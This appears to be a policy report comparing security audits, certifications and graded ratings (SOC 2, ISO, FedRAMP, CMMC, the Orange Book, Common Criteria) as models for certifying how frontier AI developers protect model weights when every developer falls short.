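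The auditor restricts each SOC 2 report to the company, its customers and business partners, regulators, and others who know enough to interpret it, mainly because other readers might misread it. The report's conclusions often depend on the assumption that customers have controls of their own, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave, so a reader who didn't know this might think the service safer than it is. The report also describes the company's defences in some detail, so companies usually ask readers to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anyone may read a SOC 3 report, which uses the same criteria but leaves out the individual tests and their results, where most failures would show.

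### One developer under both sets of rules

Suppose a standard for SL4 has 60 requirements and a developer meets 58 of them. The developer lacks the hardware limits on outgoing data, and it skipped one of its quarterly reviews of who may read the weights.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the skipped review would probably count as a minor failure. If it were the only one, the developer could get its certificate straight away with a plan to hold the next review on time. The missing hardware would count as a major failure. If it took two years to install, the developer would have no certificate in the meantime, and the certifier would have to repeat the second stage of the audit before recommending one. Under ISO/IEC 17065, either failure would be enough for the certifier to refuse a certificate. The certifier would give the developer a precise list of what was wrong without informing anyone else.

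SOC 2's ordinary security criteria don't require SL4 hardware, so the developer could leave it off its list of controls and perhaps still receive an unqualified opinion. To prevent this, the developer and the auditor would have to agree to use the weight-security standard as additional criteria, which the attestation rules allow.

The auditor would then probably issue a qualified opinion, finding that the developer meets the standard except for the limits on outgoing data. An auditor who thought the missing hardware undermined the other defences might issue an adverse opinion instead. The auditor would list the skipped review as a failed test, with the developer's explanation. A business customer who signed the confidentiality agreement could read all of this, perhaps including the date when the developer expected to install the hardware. The public would learn no more than under the ISO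 rules.

### Whether an attestation suits universal failure better

The example suggests that attestation is more useful than certification when every developer fails. An auditor can sign a truthful report on each of five failing developers, and a reader could compare them and see that one lacked only the hardware while another also let contractors skip approvals. If a certifier simply refused all five, outsiders couldn't tell them apart. A developer that had closed nine of its ten gaps would have nothing to show for the work, except perhaps a lower-level certificate, if the scheme offered one.

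But much of this advantage comes from letting customers read the findings, and a certification scheme could do that too. An ISO audit report also records every nonconformity, the evidence for it, and the auditor's judgment of how well the system works. The confidentiality rules protect the client, so the client can agree to disclosure. A certifier that required applicants to agree could tell the public more than a SOC 2 auditor normally does. This would matter a good deal for model weights, because the public has no right to a SOC 2 report.

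Certificates are also easier to act on than qualified opinions. A government can make a rule to buy only from certified developers, and an official can apply it without understanding hardware limits. A qualified opinion leaves each reader to decide whether the gap is tolerable. If every supplier has a qualified opinion, a customer who needs a frontier model will presumably tolerate the gap.

The developer also decides whether to commission an attestation, what the auditor will examine and, within the restrictions, who may see the result, so a developer that expected an adverse opinion could avoid it by not commissioning the audit. When every developer fails the standard, attestation works better than certification if a regulator requires the audit, sets the criteria and reads the full report. If the developer arranges the audit itself, a customer may learn more from the report than from a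 refusal to certify, but only about developers that chose to be open.

### The Delve allegations

The value of a private report also depends on whether the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, accused Delve, a US start-up that sells software for preparing security audits, of helping companies fake them. The writer alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote audit reports itself and had "Indian certification mills" rubber-stamp them, while telling clients that US accounting firms had produced them. The accusations cover ISO 27001 certificates as well as SOC 2 reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Shnider (2026), in *Fraudulent GRC Allegations*, relays a claim that the evidence included notes of board meetings that never happened. Shnider is an executive at Coalfire, which has a commercial interest in the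 story because it sells security assessments.

Delve disputes the allegations. Inc. reported that the company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the claims "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Press coverage is inconsistent even on whether the AI company Lovable was a client. Inc. named Lovable among the clients leaving Delve, while Infinity Compliance reported Lovable's statement that it was not a Delve customer.

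Development Corporate wrote that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained identical boilerplate, including the same grammatical errors. That alone proves little, since auditors do use standard wording and a template's mistakes can appear in every copy. A more serious allegation is that the reports contained the auditors' conclusions before clients had supplied any information, which standard templates would not explain. If this is true, the opinions were worthless, however normal each report looked.

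Keeping the reports private would have made such a scheme easier to run, because a customer typically sees one report from each supplier, and a single report full of boilerplate looks ordinary. The repetition became obvious only when somebody could compare hundreds of reports, which anyone could have done with a public archive. ISO certificates are less exposed to this weakness because anyone relying on one can check whether an accreditation body recognises the certifier. That helps only those who check, however, and Inc. reported that the allegations included certifications from unaccredited firms overseas.

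The Delve case is weaker evidence about frontier developers. Delve served start-ups that wanted a report quickly, whereas the few frontier developers can afford careful auditors and attract far more attention. However, Delve was not the only company selling cheap audits. Kelly (2026), in *Boardroom*, a column in a magazine for internal auditors, warned boards about low-cost SOC "audit mills". A frontier developer's contractors might well buy such audits, and the reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026 began with a contractor's access. A developer that accepted a contractor's SOC 2 report without further checks could be trusting an audit that nobody had carried out. IANS notes that liability may fall on companies that relied on flawed reports.

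The affair also showed that a genuine report could be dangerous if it leaked. According to Infinity Compliance, the leaked documents reportedly contained private signatures and confidential diagrams of companies' systems, although Kaushik said no sensitive data had leaked. A thief who obtained a full attestation on model weights would learn which defences were missing and for how long. A developer would have to weigh that risk each time it sent a customer a copy, whereas a certificate discloses little more than a name, a scope and a date.

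## Conditional approval with a deadline: FedRAMP and CMMC

The ISO rules let a certifier accept a plan in place of a fix when a failure is minor, but they set no common deadline for carrying out the plan. Two US government programmes do set a deadline. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, approves cloud computing services for federal agencies, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that supply the Pentagon. Both can grant approval while some requirements are still unmet. Both have also dealt with suppliers that the government could not easily do without, and in both cases it relaxed its demands.

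### How FedRAMP approves a service with open failures

Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. The government set up FedRAMP in 2011 so that they could all use one review. The provider hires an assessment firm, which tests the service against the federal controls. An agency that wants the service studies the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP then checks the package, and if it authorises the service, other agencies can reuse the work.

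A service that runs on thousands of machines nearly always has some open failures, so FedRAMP doesn't require a result with none. The provider lists each failure, with the proposed fix and a date, in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), the US name for a remediation plan. Providers traditionally had 30 days from discovery to fix a high-severity failure, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one.

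A provider that disputes an entry, or can't close it in time, files a deviation request on one of three grounds:

- False positive: the scanning software reported a flaw that isn't there.
- Risk adjustment: the flaw is real but less serious than its rating suggests, perhaps because the affected machine has no outside connection. A lower rating brings a longer deadline.
- Operational requirement: the fix would stop the service from working, so the provider asks to leave the flaw in place.

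FedRAMP traditionally refused to grant an operational requirement, which amounts to an exception, for a high-severity flaw unless the provider had first reduced the risk. If a fix depends on a patch that a software maker hasn't released, the provider can keep the entry open past its deadline as long as it checks on the maker's progress every month. An AI developer that lacks a secure chip because nobody sells one is in a similar position, except that patches usually arrive within weeks and new chips take years.

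Each month after approval, the provider must scan its systems, update the plan and share the results with the agencies that use the service. An outside firm retests some of the controls every year. If too many fixes run late, FedRAMP can demand an explanation, then a formal corrective action plan, and can finally suspend or revoke the authorisation. These steps give the provider time to catch up and the agencies time to move their data elsewhere.

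FedRAMP's public online marketplace lists the services it has authorised and those still under review, with each service's assessor and the agencies that use it. It doesn't show how many failures are open, how late the fixes are or which deviations FedRAMP has granted. Agencies can ask for the full package, but the public can't tell a service with two trivial failures from one with fifty.

In March 2025 the government announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. Providers on this route replace much of the written description of their controls with evidence that software can check, and they no longer need an agency to sponsor them. The new rules on vulnerabilities also move from the three fixed periods towards deadlines that depend on how easily an attacker could reach and exploit a flaw. For model weights, automatic checks would be of little use against a bribed employee, but they could reveal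 within hours that someone had removed a limit on outgoing data. An annual audit might miss that change for months.

The government also changed what it says an authorisation means. Guidance from 2024 called for an expert programme that could test cloud providers' security claims. The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, has since told the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". FedRAMP now aims to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. An authorisation on those terms is closer to an attestation than to a certificate, but outsiders still see only a one-word status in the marketplace.

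### What FedRAMP could not verify about GCC High

In 2026 ProPublica published an investigation into FedRAMP's approval of Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of Microsoft services for sensitive government data. Its reporters used internal memos, emails and minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside firm assessed it. That decision put the product on the marketplace as "in process", and FedRAMP began its own review in April. Agencies could use the product in the meantime. Around the same time, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had authorised many packages with details missing. FedRAMP's reviewers responded by examining new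 applications more closely.

The FedRAMP reviewers wanted diagrams of how data travels between GCC High's servers and where Microsoft encrypts and decrypts it. Without them, they couldn't tell whether a spy who tapped a connection inside the system would get readable data. Microsoft said drawing such diagrams for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with the email service, Exchange Online. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where the encryption happens. Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

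According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, which Microsoft had hired in turn as its assessors, told FedRAMP privately that they too could hardly get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence what they would not put in a report about a paying client. Kratos says that it would never sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams.

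In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the authorisation process for Microsoft's GCC High. Microsoft would have to start again if it still wanted approval. John Bergin, the company's liaison with FedRAMP, asked the Justice Department for help. The department already used GCC High, and in December its chief information officer sided with Microsoft at a meeting with Conrad. Defence contractors had also bought GCC High, and some worried that they were breaching their contracts because FedRAMP hadn't approved it.

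A new director reopened the review in 2024 with a new team. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services and found fundamental problems, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. In its summary, it reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks. The summary gave the main reason: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H."

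Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation throughout, fixed findings where possible, and since met the conditions of the authorisation. It also said that FedRAMP had never shared the critical findings with it. Bergin said the reviewers had set no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. The GSA did not answer questions about GCC High but defended FedRAMP in general, saying that reforms since 2020 had strengthened its oversight.

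Bergin's complaint has some merit, because an applicant can't be sure of meeting an unwritten requirement. But the reviewers had sent Microsoft a template showing the level of detail they expected, and other large providers supplied it.

The investigation doesn't show that hackers got into GCC High through the gaps that worried the reviewers. In 2023 Chinese state hackers did break into GCC, Microsoft's lower-cost government cloud, which FedRAMP had authorised. ProPublica also chose an extreme case, so its investigation doesn't show how often FedRAMP approves services that its reviewers distrust.

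A remediation plan can list only failures that someone has found. FedRAMP could set a deadline for a late patch, but not for fixing any flaws in the services its team never examined. An accountant with so little evidence would have declined to give an opinion. In 2025 the Justice Department learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers based in China were helping to maintain its Microsoft systems, although the department banned foreign staff from such work. Microsoft conceded that its written security plan hadn't mentioned foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has ended the practice.

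The long review also made refusal more disruptive each year. In early 2020, FedRAMP could have turned GCC High down and annoyed only one department. By the end of 2024, a refusal would have disrupted several agencies and much of the defence industry. The rule that let agencies use a product under review was meant to spare them a long wait, but it also removed much of the pressure on Microsoft to produce the diagrams. After a conditional approval, someone has to check that the conditions are met, but FedRAMP's staff has shrunk to about two dozen people, who concentrate on issuing new authorisations.

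A certifier of frontier developers would face this kind of dependence from its first day, because governments and businesses already use the models. It would do better to refuse conditional approval to any developer that won't let assessors inspect its security, and to grant it only for failures that the assessors have seen and can describe.

### How CMMC decides which failures can wait

CMMC has three levels. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and contractors check their own compliance. Level 2 has 110 requirements and protects "controlled unclassified information", such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not secret. Level 3 adds 24 requirements to protect against the most persistent attackers, including states, and the Pentagon's own assessors check compliance.

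At Level 2 a contractor starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it fails. A five-point failure could open the whole network to an attacker or let sensitive data out, while a one-point failure has a limited or indirect effect. The contractor can get conditional status only if it meets three tests in the federal regulation, which CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* reproduces as it stood in December 2025:

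- Its score divided by the number of requirements is at least 0.8, which means 88 points.
- No open failure is worth more than one point. The exception is encryption that the contractor uses but that lacks federal validation, which costs three points.
- None of six named requirements is open. They include having a security plan, escorting visitors and keeping logs of who enters the building.

The tests can produce results that look odd if one reads only the score.

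| Open failures at Level 2 | Score | Conditional status? |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve deferrable one-point failures | 98 | Yes |
| Twenty-two deferrable one-point failures | 88 | Yes |
| Twenty-three deferrable one-point failures | 87 | No |
| Encryption in use but not validated | 107 | Yes |
| One five-point failure | 105 | No |
| No logs of physical access | 109 | No |

A contractor with a score of 98 can therefore win a contract while one with 105 cannot. This is sensible if the weights are right, since a dozen incomplete procedures may matter less than one serious security gap. The pass mark is also stricter than "80 per cent" sounds. Scores run from -203 to 110, so a contractor that fails every requirement loses 313 points. One at the minimum of 88 has lost 22, or about 7 per cent of that total.

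Conditional status lasts 180 days. Within that time, an assessor has to return and check only the open requirements. If any of them is still open, the status expires. A final rule in the Federal Register (2025) lets the Pentagon award contracts to companies with conditional status, so a contractor can win contracts during those six months. According to Snodgrass (2025) in *CMMC Update*, a company that falls short of the tests when it assesses itself has failed and can't give itself conditional status.

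Level 3, which comes closest of the CMMC levels to a defence against state hackers, also allows conditional status. Each of its 24 requirements counts for one point, so no more than four can be open. The regulation lists seven that must be met before conditional status is granted. Two of them, a security operations centre and an incident response team, help an organisation detect and respond to attacks, which matters more while other defences are missing. Most of the rest concern assessing and handling risks, including those from suppliers.

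A weight-security scheme that copied these rules would give little relief to the developer in the earlier example, which met all but two of 60 requirements for SL4. The developer could finish the skipped review of who may read the weights after getting conditional approval. But the missing hardware limit on outgoing data would surely count as a five-point failure, and the developer couldn't have installed it in 180 days anyway. CMMC's conditional status helps organisations that have nearly finished, but not when everyone lacks the same essential defence.

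### Exceptions and waivers

CMMC treats a few failures as permanent. If a contractor has to use equipment that can't meet a requirement, such as a test machine that must match a weapon already in service, it can describe the machine and the substitute safeguards in its security plan. The assessor then scores the requirement as met. This is reasonable for an unusual, peripheral machine, but a certifier that applied the same rule to the servers holding a model's weights would record a missing defence as present.

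Waivers work differently. According to Mondaq's *An Unwaivering Commitment to CMMC*, the request must come from the Pentagon office making the purchase, not the contractor, and a senior acquisition official decides. A waiver can cover a single purchase or a class of purchases. It removes the need for an assessment but leaves the security requirements in force. The contractor gets no certificate, so anyone who later looks up its status won't mistake it for a company that passed.

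The official who grants the waiver also takes responsibility for the risk. Responsibility was less clear when FedRAMP authorised GCC High, because the agencies wanted the product but FedRAMP had to approve it.

GAO warned in March 2026 that frequent use of waivers could undermine CMMC's long-term viability and its purpose of verifying that contractors do what they promise. It added that waivers would not fix the underlying problems, such as a possible shortage of assessors.

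### 1,924 certificates for 80,000 contractors

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in phases over three years. From 10 November 2025, contractors mostly assessed themselves. A year later, many would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor to win a contract. About 80,000 contractors require Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov. Summit 7's *Are There Really Too Few CMMC Assessors* (2026) counts 1,924 Level 2 certificates by the end of July 2026, about 2.4 per cent of the total needed.

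Most of the others lacked a certificate because they didn't need one yet, not because they had tried and failed to get one. But on 13 July the War Department (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, suspended the second phase. It said that the costs were driving small businesses out of defence work and that there were too few assessors to do all the evaluations by November. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) notes that the decision also halted the third and fourth phases.

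Summit 7, which sells CMMC compliance services, disputes the shortage. It calculated that assessment teams could have handled 433 assessments in July, assuming that only half of the possible teams were working and that each completed two a month. The teams issued 207 certificates. Secureframe, another vendor, counted 104 authorised assessment firms and 988 certified assessors in May in its *Federal Cybersecurity Report 2026* (2026), and also found them working well below capacity. Only 23 per cent of the people it polled named a shortage of assessment firms as a top challenge. Both companies conclude that contractors weren't ready.

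Idle assessors are decent evidence that capacity wasn't limiting certification in July, but weaker evidence about November, when demand would have jumped. Summit 7 replies that the Pentagon never expected all 80,000 contractors to seek certification at once, and instead forecast 517 certificates in the first year and 16,610 a year at the peak.

Summit 7 overstates the early pace, however, when it says that contractors beat the first-year forecast with 575 certificates in the first month. An earlier Summit 7 episode, *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026), calls June's 279 certificates the largest monthly increase since the rollout began, so the 575 must include certificates from before November 2025. Even so, contractors had earned well over a thousand more by July, more than double the first-year forecast.

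At July's pace, certifying the remaining contractors would have taken more than 30 years. Certification was speeding up, so the figure isn't a forecast, but it explains why the Pentagon doubted it could enforce the requirement widely and still buy what it needed. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly.

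The suspension removed the outside assessment, but contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, score themselves and have a senior official affirm the result every year. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, cite Pentagon estimates of about $105,000 for an outside assessment. Meeting the requirements themselves costs $148,200 in the first year for a small business and $543,400 for a larger one. An honest contractor therefore saved only the assessment fee. The suspension was worth more to a contractor that had never put the defences in place and was now less likely to be caught.

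The memos also ruled out waivers during the review, but waivers were hardly needed because officials were to remove the suspended requirements from open tenders as soon as possible and from existing contracts later. According to BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, the regulation behind CMMC stayed in place, so the scoring rules and the 180-day deadline remain law.

By September the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses from contractors, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This was unsurprising, since the contractors would have paid for the assessments. Davies wanted a programme that relied less on checks at a single moment. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the review's task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in late October.

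### Deadlines that contractors had already missed

Before CMMC, the Defense Department had given contractors that handled sensitive information until the end of 2017 to implement the 110 requirements. A contractor that hadn't finished could list what was missing in a plan with no fixed expiry date. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. According to GAO, the department started CMMC in response.

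Some contractors were still far from compliant in 2026. In June, LOGZONE paid $507,144 to settle allegations that it had not put the requirements in place. Government assessors had scored it at -170, a loss of 280 of a possible 313 points, according to TrustedSec's *CMMC Is Not Cancelled* (2026). TrustedSec also describes a 2025 settlement in which Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 over a self-assessment based on a fictitious computer system.

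These are the worst cases that investigators caught, so they are weak evidence about the average contractor. But *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that self-assessed scores had reached a record high while the companies that filed them questioned their accuracy. Since the suspension, the Pentagon has relied mainly on those scores.

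Filing a false score at least exposes the company to legal risk. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that recklessly makes a false certification to the government can owe three times the damage, and an employee who reports it can receive a share of the money recovered. Fuentes and colleagues argue that the suspension increased this risk because contractors lost the outside assessment that could have shown they acted in good faith. An AI developer that misreported its security level would face the same risk only if it made the claim to the government to get paid.

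### When the date passes and everyone is still short

On paper, a contractor whose conditional CMMC status expires can't win new contracts at that level until it earns the status again. This works when a single company misses the deadline, because the Pentagon can buy from a certified competitor, whose certification also shows that the requirement is achievable.

If every bidder for a contract lost its conditional CMMC status in the same month, the Pentagon would have to go without, waive the assessment or drop the requirement. In July 2026 it dropped the requirement, four months before the deadline. Congress had similarly given US railways more time to install automatic train control shortly before their deadline. CMMC's conditional status has therefore never expired for many suppliers at once, and nobody knows whether the Pentagon would have enforced the expiry.

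A company that expects the deadline to move has less reason to spend money on meeting it, and if enough companies wait, an extension becomes unavoidable. Contractors that paid for certification by July 2026 then have higher costs than competitors that waited. This could happen faster among frontier developers than among 80,000 contractors, because there are only a handful of developers and each can watch the others.

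A certifier can't solve the problem with a stricter deadline, because it doesn't control what the government does when the deadline arrives. But it can avoid setting a single deadline for everything. For a developer working towards SL4, the plan could begin with steps the developer controls, such as reducing the number of employees who can read the weights, due within 90 days, or placing a firm order for hardware, due within six months. Missing one of these deadlines would be the developer's fault even if every competitor had missed it too. The delivery of a new chip could have a separate date tied to the manufacturer's schedule, with regular checks like those FedRAMP uses for missing patches.

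The public label also matters. FedRAMP gave GCC High the same public status as services it had examined properly, and put the warning in a report for agencies. CMMC's waiver, by contrast, allows a purchase without any certificate. If a government decides it can't stop using a developer whose plan has expired, an official can waive the requirement on the government's behalf for a stated period, and the certifier can continue to list the developer as not meeting the standard.

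## Graded security ratings: the Orange Book, Common Criteria and FIPS 140

FedRAMP gave GCC High the same label as services that reviewers had examined more fully. Grades can show such differences, and they also give some credit to applicants that fall short of the top grade. US defence officials began grading commercial computer systems in the 1980s and expected suppliers to earn higher grades over time, but very few did.

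### The Orange Book

In the 1960s computers began to serve many users at once, and the US military wanted to keep secrets on machines that people without a security clearance also used. A panel of experts reported in 1970 that the technology of the day couldn't do this safely (Lipner, 2015, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*). The Defense Department first paid for research systems, but in the late 1970s it decided instead to publish criteria that ordinary computer makers could build to and government evaluators could use to rate the results. The criteria came out in 1983 in an orange cover and became known as the Orange Book. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), ran the evaluations.

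The table follows the class definitions in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). The counts are Lipner's and include repeat evaluations of newer versions. The last column gives the nearest level in Common Criteria, a later international scheme, based on a rough mapping in Smith's *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations* (2000).

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 | Nearest Common Criteria level |
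|---|---|---|---|
| D | None: for systems that fail to earn a higher class | Not counted | None |
| C1 | Separates users from each other's data | 1 | EAL2 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of what each user does | 32 | EAL3 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, with rules that users can't override | 28 | EAL4 |
| B2 | A structured design based on a formal security model | 6 | EAL5 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | 5 | EAL6 |
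| A1 | The same functions as B3, with mathematical proof of the design | 4 | EAL7 |

The center expected suppliers to have their existing products rated C2, add the secrecy labels for B1, and then start on the classes that could really protect secrets from users without clearance. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". In the end, almost four in five evaluations were at C2 or B1.

Class D was an unusual grade because it was given to products that had failed to qualify for any higher one. Smith found that a few products had received it.

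### What A1 demanded, and who bought it

A1 required the same security functions as B3, but the supplier also had to write a mathematical model of the security rules and a formal specification of the system, and use an approved software tool to show that the specification obeyed the rules. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) explains that the proof covered only the design, and nobody had to prove that the finished program matched it.

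Early drafts of the Orange Book included a higher class, A2, which required proof of the program itself. But a trained specialist could verify only about two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. The computer maker DEC later built a security core of almost 50,000 program statements, which would have taken one person roughly 33 to 100 years to verify at that rate. The final Orange Book moved A2 into a speculative section on what might lie "beyond A1". This is a good precedent for handling a requirement that no one can meet, because the Orange Book kept A2 as a goal without asking evaluators to enforce it.

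The computer scientists Boyer and Moore rejected the compromise. They called proving the design without proving the code a "travesty of mathematical proof", since the running program might not match the design. Peter Neumann, who worked on verified systems at the research institute SRI, replied that correct code was worthless if the design was wrong. He also pointed out that suppliers would release several new versions before anyone finished proving an old one.

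Meeting even the reduced requirement took years. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first A1 system, got its rating in 1985 after its developers did much of the analysis by hand. Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, entered development in 1984 and received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation. DEC conceived a system intended for A1 in 1981 and began full field tests in late 1989. By then the intended hardware was old and customers were moving from shared machines to workstations. DEC cancelled the product in 1990, before it had a rating.

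Suppliers who reached A1 found few buyers. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent over B3, so the company aimed for B3. One developer told MacKenzie and Pottinger that government tenders would imply strong security requirements, which officials would then waive or weaken. Export controls also excluded many foreign customers.

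Lipner also blames weak demand. He isn't neutral, because he was the DEC manager who cancelled its A1 system, but Honeywell's sales support his claim. The standard was also partly at fault. Its central idea, strict secrecy labels, suited a few military sites, but in a Navy trial an email system built on it was almost unusable. Some buyers avoided the upper classes because they didn't want what those classes offered, rather than because they found good security too expensive.

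### "C2 by '92"

With few systems rated in the upper classes, the government turned to a middle one. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems within five years, under the slogan "C2 by '92".

Lipner's figures suggest that the C2 requirement worked, though late. Suppliers completed 12 C2 evaluations by 1990 and another 20 by 1998. Evaluations of all classes peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline. Most large suppliers eventually had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and a government customer could hardly buy one without that rating. Lipner leaves open whether suppliers would have added individual logins and activity records anyway.

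Over the same years, suppliers stopped beginning work on new products for B2 and above. The C2 policy probably didn't cause this, because the market for those products was already failing. But the policy gave suppliers no reason to go beyond C2, and the National Research Council criticised the evaluation process for not rewarding security that exceeded the written requirements.

Even C2 was harder to achieve than it looked. An early draft named IBM's RACF as a candidate for the class, but in 1984 RACF received only C1, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files contained no data from deleted ones. A competing product, ACF2, had that protection and received C2. In this case, customers could learn of a real difference between two rival products from their grades.

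Other disputes arose because the later drafts no longer included examples of suitable systems. Evaluators and suppliers argued over what the text meant in an online forum that ran to more than 2,500 entries. One evaluator defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluators felt might be relevant to security. Suppliers ended up hiring people to write design documents that only the evaluators read. Decades later, Microsoft's liaison made a similar complaint about FedRAMP. A certifier of AI developers could prevent such complaints by publishing worked examples for each level.

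### Common Criteria: a grade for the checking

European governments wrote their own criteria, and by 1999 they and the United States had agreed on a shared replacement, Common Criteria. The Orange Book had tied thorough checking to a fixed list of security functions, and Common Criteria separated the two. The supplier writes a "security target" that specifies the functions and the part of the product it wants a laboratory to evaluate. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, describes how closely the laboratory examined them. EAL1 involves basic tests of the functions, EAL4 adds a methodical review of the design, and EAL7 requires formal proof.

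The separation helped makers of simple products, who no longer had to add functions they didn't need. But buyers couldn't tell from an EAL alone how secure a product was. A firewall maker could leave the remote administration feature out of the target and get EAL4 for the rest. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006) found that suppliers could even withdraw a feature from the target after a laboratory had discovered flaws in it. The committee that sets US policy for national security systems warned that a place on the list of validated products did not by itself mean a product was secure.

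Many buyers missed this. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the US scheme in *Summary of the Review of the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)* (Larsen, Burton and colleagues, 2006). Its interviewers heard 31 times that few people had the knowledge to understand an evaluation, and seven times that most defence buyers cared only whether a product had a certificate. The interviews weren't a representative poll, but these buyers worked in an organisation that takes secrecy seriously and has experts to ask.

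Suppliers encouraged the confusion with sales literature that gave the EAL but not the properties tested, according to GovLoop's *Common Criteria What Some Vendors Don't Tell You*. An Orange Book grade could mislead in the same way. In 1996 the military was using Microsoft's Windows NT more and more, but the system's C2 rating applied only to machines with disabled floppy drives and no network connection.

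Smith's survey of official lists found 242 evaluations between 1984 and 1999, most of them at levels equivalent to EAL3 or EAL4. He writes that American officials had hoped firms like IBM and DEC would upgrade their standard systems and then do the extra work for a high rating, but that this "never happened." Nearly all the highly rated products were made specially for the military or the intelligence agencies.

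That cluster fits what buyers asked for. Smith says the British government enforced its rule on evaluated products and often set the minimum at EAL4 or its European equivalent. Under the international agreement, member countries recognised each other's certificates only up to EAL4, so a supplier that went higher paid more for a rating that other governments didn't have to accept. Suppliers also shopped around on price. An American B1 evaluation had cost one supplier about $2.5 million, while the usual estimate for a roughly comparable European one was $1 million. After 1996, fewer than a quarter of evaluations took place in the United States.

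Competition put some upward pressure on ratings. *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by Corsec, a consultancy that prepares companies for evaluation, describes an "arms race" in which suppliers sought higher EALs than their competitors. This made evaluations slower and more expensive because the laboratories had more documents to read. A supplier could get a higher EAL with a narrow target and a lot of paperwork, so a higher EAL didn't necessarily mean a safer product.

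### Why the US scheme gave up the ladder

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the NSA-run body in charge of the US scheme, began to move away from EALs in 2009. *EAL Certification is Dead*, from the security vendor Forum Systems, says this was because EALs gave a false sense of security, since suppliers chose what the laboratory examined and then advertised the grade. NIAP stopped accepting EAL-based evaluations in 2013, according to *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing* from Black Box, which also sells security products.

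NIAP now uses protection profiles. A profile lists the functions that one type of product, such as a firewall, must have and the tests that a laboratory must run on them. A product must conform exactly to get a certificate. According to NIAP (2023), government agencies, suppliers, academics and laboratories write the profiles together. atsec's *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality* explains that a profile must also cover the main purpose for which a supplier markets the product, so suppliers can no longer get a certificate by defining the target narrowly.

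In the late 1990s independent researchers showed that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others, according to Lipner, and the scheme's members eventually concluded that the detailed design reviews had brought no benefit. In 2014 NIAP said that broad evaluations of operating systems, the original purpose of the Orange Book, weren't worth their cost. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, had already said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that the scheme was sound but "not cost-effective".

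Defenders of grades also had some evidence. GAO found that 15 of 18 federal agencies saw benefits in evaluated products. NIAP officials said that nearly every evaluation found flaws and led to two or three fixes on average. Six of seven suppliers said the process had improved how they developed software. But all of them had a stake in the scheme, and NIAP had collected no data on whether it worked, partly because of confidentiality agreements between laboratories and suppliers.

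A better argument for grades is that people can use them. One of MacKenzie and Pottinger's interviewees said that programme managers had little idea what a B2 rating involved but knew how to use one. He thought later schemes let suppliers pick and choose, and that buyers would get hurt. Larsen and colleagues suggested keeping grades but tying each one to a type of use, with one for homes, one for businesses and one for national security.

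Other countries kept the evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles* includes an American document with no EAL and a German one that requires EAL3 plus resistance to highly capable attackers. ISO (2022) still includes the EALs in the international standard.

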